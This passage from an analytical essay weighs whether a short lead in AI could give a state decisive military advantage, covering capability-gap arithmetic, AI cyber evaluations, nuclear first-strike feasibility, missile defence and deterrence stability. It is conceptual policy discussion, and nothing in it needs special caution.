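The second premise is that advanced AI could give one state a decisive advantage. For that to happen, a country with better AI models would have to use them to speed up research that led to new weapons or cyber tools. It would then have to make those weapons in quantity and train its forces to use them, and the weapons would have to be good enough to win a war. The country would have to do all this before its rivals caught up, so the slowest step matters most.

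### The strong version

Aschenbrenner made the best-known case that a lead in AI could become a military lead in *Situational Awareness*. He imagined billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than any human, and argued that they could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compared this to the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks and between 20,000 and 50,000 people.

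Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. In a rapid intelligence explosion, a few months might be enough, because AI could go from roughly human level to far better in that time. The first superintelligent systems might even win without large numbers of new weapons, for example by disabling an opponent's armed forces through hacking. He expected the advantage to hold even against a nuclear power.

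The Gulf War is an imperfect comparison because the coalition's lead was in equipment that its troops already had. The US Army had been receiving Abrams tanks since 1980, and the coalition spent more than five months assembling its forces before it attacked. When a laboratory designs a better tank, the tanks still have to be built and their crews trained.

Jim Mitre of RAND gave a US Senate subcommittee a more cautious version in March 2025, based on a paper he had written with his colleague Joel Predd. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) describes two ways AGI might change the balance of power. One is a "wonder weapon" that appears suddenly and gives its first owner a large advantage. Mitre's example is an AI so good at finding and exploiting holes in computer defences that its owner could launch a "splendid first cyber strike", leaving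 the enemy unable to launch a cyberattack in return. He asked the senators to imagine an AI company announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the best 1% of people.

The other is a gradual shift in what makes a country strong. AGI might change whether it is easier to hide or to find things, whether a few precise weapons beat many cheap ones, and whether commanders should make decisions at headquarters or delegate them. For example, if AI made it easy to find any vehicle on a battlefield, an army built around tanks would lose much of its value, and one with thousands of disposable drones would gain.

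Being first matters most with a wonder weapon. In a gradual shift, Mitre thinks being good at adopting the technology matters more than being first, and he cites the history of military innovation in support. He said only that AGI "might" have either effect. In his spoken testimony, he advised the government to look for possible routes to a wonder weapon by letting military staff experiment with AI.

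### The arithmetic of a lead

A lead of a few months matters more the faster AI is improving. If capability doubles every *D* months and a rival follows the same path *L* months behind, the leader's capability is 2^(*L*/*D*) times the rival's.

One way to measure a model's capability is by the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Amadori and colleagues cite an estimate by the research organisation METR that this length was doubling every seven months. More recent estimates, including one by Anthropic, are closer to four months. A hypothetical doubling time of one month represents an intelligence explosion.

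| Lead | Ratio if capability doubles every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2 | 16 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 64 |
| 7 months | 2 | 3.4 | 128 |
| 14 months | 4 | 11 | 16,384 |

A six-month lead therefore gives a ratio of 2.8 at roughly the current pace and 64 in an intelligence explosion. At the current pace, a country would need a two-year lead to reach 64, so the claim that a few months could be decisive depends heavily on an intelligence explosion.

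If both countries keep the same doubling time, the ratio of their capabilities stays constant. It grows only when the leader speeds up first. Suppose a country with a six-month lead starts to double its capability every month, while its rival still takes four months. Over the next six months, the ratio rises from 2.8 to 64. The rival then reaches the level at which the leader sped up, and it too starts doubling every month. If the leader has meanwhile run short of chips and slowed to its old pace, the ratio returns to 2.8 after another six months.

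In this example, the ratio would be above 10 for about seven months, and the leader would have to build and use its new weapons in roughly that time. According to Amadori and colleagues, adherents of the dominance doctrine instead expect the gap to keep growing because the leader's AI would also solve shortages of chips and energy.

The ratio does not measure military power. A model that can complete a 28-hour task is not 2.8 times as dangerous as one that can complete a 10-hour task. If an important cyber attack would take an expert 20 hours, only the first model could carry it out, and that difference might matter enormously. If both models could carry out the attack, or neither could, the same ratio might not matter at all. The ratio also leaves out ships, shells and trained crews.

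### How large the lead is now

Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts such models about three months behind the best closed ones in October 2025 and four months behind in early 2026.

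The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office, reached similar results when it tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and level on cyber tasks with a Claude model that was four months older.

The size of the gap depends on the test. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the American models on school mathematics competitions, where every model scored at least 95%. On a software test that CAISI keeps private, it scored 42%, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80%. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. One likely reason is that developers can prepare a model for a test they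 have seen.

In the autumn of 2026, observers disagreed about whether the US lead over China in AI was growing or shrinking. The research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3% in October, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. The 3% figure came from one benchmark, on which DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4. Percentage differences look small when scores are near the maximum of 100. DeepSeek's model lost 14% more points than Anthropic's.

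A Tom's Hardware article, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that the gap might instead grow to nine months. The US government had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia, and American companies had made their models harder to copy. Even if that guess proves right, a nine-month gap would give a ratio of less than five at a four-month doubling time.

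These tests generally cover models that companies have released, so they are weak evidence of what armed forces have installed. If one military adopts new models faster than the other, the gap between the two militaries could be smaller or larger than the gap between the laboratories.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Anthropic has published evidence that AI is doing a growing share of the work of developing AI. The company says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its products and systems in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. It also says that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. These figures need independent confirmation, because Anthropic sells Claude and used its own models to make the second estimate.

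Even if they are right, Claude could do a large share of the work without making the research much faster. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, the research would go about 35% faster. Much of the rest may be hard to speed up because researchers have to wait for computers to run their experiments, and better programming would not give them more chips.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) raises another doubt, citing an argument that each increase in computing power and data improves AI less than the one before. This would make it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. AI might get round this by inventing more efficient training methods, and the next AI might invent still better ones. Nobody knows whether those gains would also shrink with each step.

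Epoch AI's index of general capability is the best available check on AI progress from outside the companies. According to Epoch AI, the most capable models' scores have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Models without this ability have improved by only six points a year. Progress therefore sped up once, when reasoning models arrived, and has been steady since.

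A self-sustaining acceleration should eventually make the trend line curve upwards. The line had not curved upwards by September 2026, even though Claude had gone from writing almost none of Anthropic's code to writing most of it. This suggests that writing code had not been the bottleneck in research.

One reason for caution is that the index has no natural unit, so a straight line on it is compatible with exponential growth in something else, such as the length of tasks. Another is that most of the rise in the research that Claude leads happened too recently to show up in finished models. For now, the evidence fits a doubling time of about four months much better than one month.

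### Cyber attack as the shortest route

A short lead in AI is most likely to have military effects through cyber attack, because software needs no factory and its owner can copy it in seconds. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tracked AI models' cyber skills since 2023. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models could do the work of an apprentice that year, and in 2025 they began to complete tasks that usually require ten years of experience.

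The institute also tests whether models can attack a whole simulated network without help. One of its simulations has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert around 20 hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these attacks. In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework, which none of its earlier models had reached.

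Success in these simulations does not show that a model could disable a modern military. AISI's networks have no active defenders and lack some of the protective software a well-run organisation would have. Many military systems are also cut off from the internet. A splendid first cyber strike would have to work against many different systems at once, including some the attacker had never seen. Rehearsing it fully on the real targets would alert the enemy.

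In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon similarly thinks AGI could not make an attack to disarm a nuclear power reliable, because the task is so complex and cannot be tested in the real world.

The need for secrecy creates another problem for the attacker. Pimpale distinguishes capabilities that a state can reveal and still use, such as nuclear weapons, from those that stop working once others know about them. Many cyber weapons are of the second kind, because defenders can repair a weakness once they learn of it. A state would therefore find it hard to control a rival for long by threatening it with such weapons.

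The lead in cyber capability is also short. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute tested models on 70 separate tasks and on its simulated networks. The gap was larger on the networks, but the institute treats those results as weaker evidence. It also warns that its results don't show how large the gap is in other capabilities.

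In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated the lead at six to seven months. A country can do damage without having the best model. Epoch AI also found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, could produce working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using weaknesses that its developers had fixed in the code but not yet in the version users had.

The most recent American models may be harder for open models to match. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and declined to predict whether open models would repeat them. British and American testers later examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models.

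A state with a six-month cyber lead could probably do serious harm in that time. It could also use the same models to repair its own systems, as AISI hopes defenders will do before open models catch up. But shutting down an enemy's communications would decide a war only if the attacker could exploit the confusion before the enemy restored them, which would usually require conventional forces already in position.

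### Laboratories, factories and armies

Physical weapons would take longer. Pimpale notes that inventing them may require experiments, large amounts of power and other things that intelligence cannot replace. Engineers have to fire a new missile to learn whether it flies straight, and they may have to do so in rain, in extreme cold and against jamming. AI could reduce the number of physical tests by simulating most of them and choosing the rest more carefully, and robots could run experiments day and night. But a simulation's accuracy depends on earlier measurements, which may not exist for a truly new weapon.

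Pimpale expects early superintelligence to start with weapons that people can already imagine and would probably have built within 20 to 50 years anyway. The research would be shorter because scientists would already understand some of the principles, but the state would still have to make the weapons in large numbers.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum regard production as a serious obstacle. They cite Ding and Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and doubted that AI would quickly lead to military dominance. On this view, a country's strength depends mainly on how many important weapons, such as drones, it has, and robotics has been improving too slowly for AI to increase that number greatly soon.

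Aschenbrenner argues that robots would build factories that make more robots. He thinks economic growth could reach tens of per cent a year, producing millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. But at such rates, a country would need a lead of years, rather than months, to gain a large economic advantage. An economy growing at 30% a year takes more than two and a half years to double. If two equal economies began growing at this rate seven months apart, the leader's would be only about 17% larger. Aschenbrenner himself allows up to a decade for the leader's economy to become much larger than the others.

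The country with the best AI might not have the most factories. Aschenbrenner points out that in a decade China added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. If China learned to make a new drone a year after the United States did, it might still make more of them.

Armed forces must then learn to use what the factories make. A new weapon may need different tactics, spare parts and communications, and Pimpale warns that it may not work properly when first used in real conditions. Checking for faults also takes time. The Pentagon, for example, has until 2028 to assess the AI in its major systems. A frightened government could skip the checks, but it would then discover any faults in battle.

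Ukraine had a lead of 18 months to two years in drone management software, about three times the average gap between American and Chinese AI models, but this did not win it the war. The lead covered only one type of software, and Russia had more soldiers and weapons. A general lead in AI would affect far more of a military, but it would face the same kind of resistance from an opponent with greater numbers.

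China may be better placed to adopt AI than its model rankings suggest. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), most Chinese laboratories publish their models and charge much less than foreign competitors. Developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by the time the paper appeared. Much of this use is commercial and will not prepare an army for combat, but it could give China many engineers who know how to fit AI into machinery and logistics.

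### Copying and catching up

A leader also has to protect its models from theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scale of five security levels for AI companies, of which only the highest would stop a top-priority operation by a powerful state. Experts generally put the companies at level two or three. If spies stole a model and their country had the chips to run it, the lead would shrink to the progress the company had made since finishing that model.

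Aschenbrenner agreed that this was a danger. He expected China to steal the key methods for AGI, and perhaps a finished model, unless American laboratories became much more secure. His prediction of a decisive lead for the United States therefore depended on companies making the security improvements he was urging.

Competitors can also learn from a model without hacking its developer, by training a new model on its answers, a method called distillation. Tom's Hardware reports a widespread belief that Chinese laboratories have made much of their progress this way, though several of them deny it. American companies have been trying to stop distillation, and how long a lead can last will depend partly on whether they succeed.

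A rival does not have to match the leader's AI to avoid being dominated. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels and suggest that a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A country slightly behind could use AI to find security holes in its own networks, design decoys and work out how to counter the leader's new drones. It might also try sabotage.

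No one knows how large a lead would be enough. In Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, a woman who studies China at the research organisation GovAI recalls asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needed to be and getting no clear answer.

Supporters of the strong version can reply that AI would shorten all these delays. It could plausibly speed up research, plan factories, write training courses for officers and guard laboratories against spies. But a lead of a few months would be decisive only if AI shortened every delay at about the same time, because two years spent building a factory would use up the lead no matter how fast the research went. The rival would also get similar help a few months later.

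With today's gaps and rates of progress, the leading country would probably lose its AI advantage before it could manufacture a new generation of weapons. A lead of several years, or an intelligence explosion that also sped up factories, would be far more dangerous because the leader might then be able to build an arsenal before its rival had a comparable model.

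## Could AI overcome nuclear deterrence?

A decisive strategic advantage would be hardest to gain over rivals with nuclear weapons, because no state can simply rule a country that can still destroy its cities. James Fearon, in his essay for Kreps and colleagues, gives the example of North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. Before 1945, such a country would have needed a great power as an ally to be safe from other great powers, but North Korea's nuclear weapons now make invasion very unlikely even without one.

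That safety depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after an attack. Fearon, drawing on the strategist Thomas Schelling, points out that a nuclear state can devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army. He compares older wars between great powers to wrestling matches, in which size and strength counted most, but sees a conflict between nuclear powers as more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger opponent.

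To escape retaliation, a state with advanced AI would have to destroy its rival's weapons before launch, shoot them down in flight, or block the order to fire. It could also try to win without provoking a nuclear response.

### Why 99% is not enough

Strategists call an attack that destroys a rival's entire nuclear arsenal a "splendid first strike". It has to be almost perfect, because a single warhead over a major American city could kill a million people, according to an estimate in the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025).

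Suppose the defender has 100 warheads, and the attacker has a 99% chance of stopping each one, either on the ground or in flight. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of stopping all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%. That leaves about a 63% chance that at least one warhead gets through. For a 95% chance of stopping them all, the attacker would need about a 99.95% chance of stopping each one.

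| Chance of stopping each warhead | Chance that at least one of 100 gets through | Chance that at least one of 200 gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |
| 99% | 63% | 87% |
| 99.5% | 39% | 63% |
| 99.95% | 5% | 10% |

Combining methods helps less than one might expect. If a first strike destroyed 95% of the defender's warheads and missile defences stopped 90% of the rest, the attacker would have a 99.5% chance of stopping each warhead but still a 39% chance of losing at least one city. The defender could raise that to 63% by doubling its arsenal.

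### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Missile silos don't move, so an attacker knows where they are, but a weapon has to land almost on top of one to destroy it. Submarines are much harder to attack because the attacker first has to find them. Russia and China also carry some of their missiles on large trucks, which can hide in tunnels or under bridges.

Seawater blocks radar, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said in a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours that the search covers tens of millions of square miles of increasingly noisy ocean. Modern submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other underwater.

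AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors. A steel hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, for instance, and a moving submarine can leave a wake on the surface. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) proposes a large fleet of radar satellites to look for such wakes day and night. Other satellites would use lasers, which he says could detect even a stationary submarine at depths of up to 200 metres. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine. Pimpale, who works at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, expects AI to make such projects affordable by the mid-2030s.

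Physics would limit all these methods. Wakes are visible only in certain conditions, lasers need clear weather, and most underwater drones have little endurance and can communicate secretly only over short distances. The defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarine noise to create false targets. Russia and China could also keep their submarines near home, behind their own underwater sensors. Fearon mentions a colleague's suggestion that submarines could hide in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where enemy anti-submarine forces could not reach them.

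From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy tracked many Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters near Iceland to reach the open Atlantic. But it could never find all of them at once. Winter-Levy says that one submarine may carry up to 200 warheads, so an attack that missed even one could fail.

Mobile launchers are a more promising target for AI because it is already good at recognising vehicles in pictures. The United States probably collects more satellite data than its analysts can examine, and Beijing's military parades provide plenty of photographs for training the software.

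The attacker must also strike before the launcher has gone far. Half an hour after it was last seen, a launcher travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 30 kilometres of that spot, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. After ten minutes the area would be about 310 square kilometres, so faster analysis and faster missiles would greatly help the attacker. But if the launcher drove twice as fast, the area would be four times as large. Roads and terrain would make the real search areas smaller.

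The defender has other simple countermeasures. Crews can cover roads with netting, move under cloud or at night, and send out decoy trucks. In a crisis, a state could attack the satellites overhead. AI could also make deception more convincing. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that AI may act as a "fog of war machine". An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point gives examples such as false images in a satellite feed and underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine.

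Geist also argues that even the most advanced computer might be unable to combine the sensor data well enough for a splendid first strike. Winter-Levy was not sure he would go that far, but a weaker claim is enough to show why such a strike would be difficult. If the attacker sees 300 possible launchers and only 100 are real, it must either identify the real ones or destroy all 300.

### Shooting missiles down

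An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) burns its engines for three to five minutes, coasts through space for 20 to 30, and re-enters the atmosphere in the last minute. The American Physical Society explains why interception is difficult throughout:

- While the engines burn, the missile is easy to see. An interceptor launched from land, sea or air must usually start within about 500 kilometres of the point of interception, less than a minute after sensors detect the launch.
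- In space there is more time, but no air to slow down light objects. Decoys and debris therefore travel along with the warhead, and the defence has to tell them apart.
- Air strips away the light decoys only in the last ten seconds or so. An interceptor has to be close to the target to use that time, so each battery protects only a small area.

The physicists judged that American defences would probably remain poor for 15 years, even against attacks by one or ten North Korean missiles. They studied ordinary engineering progress, so superintelligence might do better. AI could help to predict missiles' paths and recognise decoys. But the software would need good data about the decoys, and an enemy could disguise them or mislead observers during its own missile tests.

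The defence of Israel in April 2024 gives some idea of what good missile defences can do. Israel and its partners apparently intercepted 60% to 80% of the Iranian ballistic missiles that had not failed on their own. At an 80% interception rate, an attack with ten nuclear warheads would have an 89% chance of getting at least one through. ICBM warheads also travel more than twice as fast as those missiles.

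Interceptors in orbit could reach an ICBM while its engines were still burning. But satellites in low orbit constantly circle the Earth, so most would be too far away when a missile was launched. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system like Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, would need 7,800 satellites to engage ten ICBMs launched almost at once, or 780 per missile (SpacePolicyOnline, *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*, 2026).

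The CBO put the cost of the whole Golden Dome system at $1.2 trillion over 20 years. A full-scale attack by Russia or China could still overwhelm it, according to DefenseScoop (2026). NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) reports that General Guetlein, who runs the program, objects that outsiders simply multiply the costs of older systems. He has also said he will not put the interceptors meant to hit missiles while their engines are burning into production if they are unaffordable. Defense One reports that the CBO's total would drop to $448 billion without space-based interceptors.

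Pimpale agrees that missile defence has been too expensive to work but thinks AI could make interceptors cheaper than the missiles they stop. In his example, a country can add a missile for $1 million, while its opponent must spend $10 million on an interceptor to stop it. If AI did most of the design and engineering, the interceptor might cost $100,000, and building more missiles would become a losing strategy.

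This example requires costs to fall by a factor of 100, but Pimpale forecasts only a factor of ten, which would make an interceptor as expensive as the missile. Defending from orbit looks even more expensive. At the CBO's ratio of 780 satellites per missile, countering a $1 million missile would take $78 million worth of interceptors, even at $100,000 each. Fewer would be needed if the missiles were spread over a wide area or if the interceptors could also strike later in flight.

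Pimpale's evidence for the savings comes partly from the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. If AI removed all their spending on research, development and administration, 31% to 51% of their costs would remain, a roughly two- to threefold reduction. The rest of a tenfold reduction would have to come from cheaper parts and production, which he also expects.

A state worried about a good missile shield could deliver its weapons in other ways. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. Fearon adds that smugglers get large quantities of drugs into well-guarded countries and might do the same with small nuclear devices. Missile interceptors would not stop these alternatives, although the alternatives could be slower or more dangerous for the state that used them.

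### Blocking the order to fire

A cyber attack on nuclear command and control is probably the most plausible way for AI to weaken deterrence. Command and control includes the sensors, headquarters and communications that let leaders detect an attack and order a reply. An AI might find faults in the software, confuse the warning system or interrupt launch orders. The cyber attack could be brief if missiles were already on their way to destroy the target's nuclear weapons.

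The 63% figure assumes that each warhead succeeds or fails independently, but a cyber attack that disabled the command system could stop all of them together. Suppose the attacker has a 90% chance of blocking every launch order until it has destroyed the weapons and, if that fails, a 99% chance of stopping each warhead separately. The chance that at least one warhead gets through then falls from 63% to about 6%.

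Shared failures can also hurt the attacker. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a new kind of decoy fools all the attacker's sensors and all 100 warheads get through, and a 99% chance that none do. Each warhead still has a 1% chance of getting through, and the average number that do is still one. But the attacker now has a small chance of total disaster instead of a large chance of losing a city or two. The attacker therefore can't judge the risk just by estimating how often each interception works.

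Nuclear states try to avoid depending on any single system. Lalwani says American nuclear command and control has more than 150 components, and some countries' command bunkers are 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions for their commanders to follow if they conclude that Britain has been destroyed. Russia has Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for launching after the leadership is dead. Cutting communications might therefore trigger retaliation instead of preventing it.

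Goldstein and Salib note in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) that nuclear weapons themselves are old technology and are not connected to networks that a hacker could enter. But they think AI might attack the systems that transmit launch orders. The United States is now moving its command systems from analogue to digital technology (Federation of American Scientists, *On the Precipice*, 2026). This could give attackers more software faults to find, although AI could also help defenders repair them.

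Fearon recommends printing codes on paper and separating systems more strictly from outside networks. He also thinks damage to communications would be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow it with bombs or overthrow the government. The attacker would probably also need access to the system well in advance, and a defender who noticed the intrusion might mistake it for the beginning of a nuclear attack.

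### Winning without a nuclear attack

A country with much better AI might instead hope to conquer a nuclear rival with drones, cyber attacks and conventional weapons, but the rival could still fire its missiles as its army collapsed. Aschenbrenner imagined tiny drones disabling the missiles first. That would be another splendid first strike, so the drones would still have to find every missile-carrying submarine and truck.

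AI might not even favour conventional attackers. Fearon expects better sensors and targeting to help defenders more than attackers, because attacking troops are exposed when they cross open ground. He makes an exception for a state that could disable all of an opponent's military communications while keeping its own. Such a state might win quickly, though it would still have to worry about nuclear retaliation.

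Nuclear weapons do not protect everything a state cares about. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because few people would believe that the United States would risk its own cities to defend Ukraine. Goldstein and Salib therefore think a country with AGI could win proxy wars even if nuclear deterrence held. If China had AGI, the United States could probably still protect its own territory but might be unable to prevent Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

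Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and some have no nuclear-armed ally. A state that led in AI could plausibly dominate many of them. But as long as it could not overrule its nuclear rivals, it would not be a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

Economic pressure has a poor record against nuclear states. Winter-Levy says the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic strength, yet they have had little success changing its government's behavior. Political manipulation is harder to rule out. Fearon concedes that AI-enabled mind control would defeat deterrence, but considers it fanciful. Blackmailing or bribing a few officers is much less far-fetched, because spies already do it. Whether this could disable an entire arsenal depends on how many people would have to cooperate.

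### How quickly could a rival respond?

Fearon, Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to survive mainly because the attacker has to solve every part of the problem, while only a few of the defender's weapons need to survive. Pimpale would answer that the defender cannot keep adding silos and decoys indefinitely if the country with better AI can counter each one more cheaply. That country could also build satellites, interceptors and underwater drones at the same time.

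They could reply that netting, decoys and paper codes are already cheap. Cheaper engineering also would not let the attacker rehearse the strike. Pimpale's argument is stronger against large projects, such as new silos and submarines, than against these simple measures.

Goldstein and Salib are between these positions. They are "unsure" whether AGI would defeat nuclear deterrence, and they warn against both underrating AI and imagining systems that can do anything. Fearon similarly objects to arguments that answer every proposed defence by giving AGI another extraordinary power. He is right that such arguments can continue indefinitely. But some surprises are possible within the laws of physics, and listing today's countermeasures does not rule them out.

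Much depends on timing. Winter-Levy compares how quickly AI could give a state a military advantage with how quickly its rivals could adapt. Pimpale's plan would take years, and other countries would see the satellites being launched. If American models stayed only months ahead of Chinese ones, as they are now, China would have comparable AI long before the system was complete. His scenario would therefore require a much longer lead or much faster progress.

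A software breakthrough could be harder to notice. If a state suddenly became much better at analysing data it already had, its rivals might not know that their launchers had become easier to find, so they would have no reason to add decoys. This kind of secret advantage is the best argument against relying on countermeasures, though the attacker would still have to act on what it had found before anything changed.

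### Would a leader order the attack?

People also disagree about how many warheads must survive a first strike to deter it. Many scholars think that a strike is pointless if even 10% of a large arsenal survives, because the retaliation would still be devastating. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, see an enormous difference between losing two cities and losing 20. As Winter-Levy explains, they think a state that can limit damage can make more believable threats. AI might therefore give a state more bargaining power without making a splendid first strike possible.

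Pimpale thinks better accuracy could make leaders more willing to attack. Precise missiles could carry smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands. That would weaken one moral objection to a first strike. Smaller warheads would not protect the attacker's own cities from any enemy weapons that survived.

A leader would also have to trust a plan that nobody had tested. The United States could practise tracking its own submarines and attacking models of foreign networks, but it could not rehearse against every Chinese or Russian weapon at once. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that gave the location of all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty.

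Suppose the system calculates that the strike has a 99% chance of success, but there is a 10% chance that its model of the enemy is badly wrong and the strike will fail. The overall chance of success is then only about 89%. Raising the system's estimate to 99.9% would increase the overall chance only to about 90%. The president would need to know whether the system had missed a submarine or mistaken a decoy for a launcher, and the enemy would have done its best to hide its submarines and make its decoys convincing.

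For these reasons, a planned attack outside a crisis seems unlikely. Fearon worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. A leader who thought war was coming anyway might accept a much lower chance of success. AI could increase the danger by making a first strike look more promising, even if it remained very risky.

### The danger of fearing disarmament

A state that doubts its second-strike capability will probably try to restore it, and some ways of doing so are dangerous. The simplest is to build more weapons. The American Physical Society says that missile defence brings "decisive protection only once it is nearly perfect", but that it affects the arms race immediately. Russia has announced several new weapons designed to get past American defences, and China appears to be building hundreds of silos. Fear of missile defences is only one possible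 motive for these programmes.

The CBO warned that the consequences of a new American missile shield would depend on how adversaries perceived it, as quoted in Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026). A shield that could stop only half of an attack might still frighten a government that expected to have few weapons left after a first strike.

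States can also decide to launch sooner. Under a policy of launch on warning, a country fires when its sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. This protects missiles in silos but leaves little time to recognise a false alarm. Pimpale notes that a missile launched from a submarine on a low path could travel 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes. The president or general deciding whether to fire would spend part of that time learning what had happened.

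Even a small increase in the annual risk of an accidental launch would matter over time. In a hypothetical case, if a new policy raised that risk from 0.1% to 1%, the chance of an accidental launch over 50 years would rise from about 5% to nearly 40%. A policy that makes a deliberate attack less likely could therefore still make nuclear war more likely overall.

A government that feared its leaders would be killed might let more officers order a launch. It might also automate retaliation. Goldstein and Salib describe a "dead hand" that would fire unless someone regularly sent a coded message to stop it. This system might deter an enemy from attacking the leadership, but a lost message could start a war. They also imagine a weak state threatening to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory in the hope that the smoke would cause a worldwide nuclear winter.

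Some governments and analysts have seriously considered automating nuclear launches. According to the Modern War Institute, North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. Some American analysts have called for an AI-enabled dead hand. Peters (2026), of the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues against such ideas in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*. He wants the Pentagon to use AI to study how conflicts might escalate, but thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

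China and the United States agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, welcome this as a first step. They also report that putting AI into nuclear operations is not a priority for the Pentagon, although it has made some progress in areas such as cyber security. Human control of the final decision would still leave some danger, because a person with five minutes to decide might accept whatever a machine recommends.

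Winter-Levy and Lalwani suggest that governments check their nuclear systems for faults that advanced AI could exploit and include AI experts in nuclear planning. They also advise officials to be careful about claiming that AI will produce a wonder weapon, since rivals may believe them. Pimpale considers a treaty that would limit satellites, interceptors or computing power for military research, but thinks the leading country would have no reason to sign because only the weaker side would benefit. He overlooks that the treaty could make the leader safer too, because a frightened rival might put its missiles on a hair trigger and destroy the leader's cities in response to a false alarm.

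## Would a state with a decisive advantage rule the world?

The claim's third premise is that a state with a decisive advantage would use it to establish lasting rule over the others. Its leaders would have to choose to dominate, and their successors would have to keep control permanently. The closest historical test is the period from July 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs.

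### The American nuclear monopoly

The American arsenal was small at first, with about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. The United States stored them in pieces, and a team of about 40 people needed two days to put one together. For most of the period, American bombers needed airfields in Britain or other friendly countries to reach the main Soviet cities. The American armed forces also shrank from 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947.

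Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, describes a hard way and a gentle way in which the United States could have tried to form a singleton. The hard way was to build as many nuclear bombs as possible and threaten to destroy the industry behind any other country's nuclear programme, and to do so if necessary. The threat would have applied to allies as well as enemies, including Britain, which had helped to build the American bomb and decided in January 1947 to make its own.

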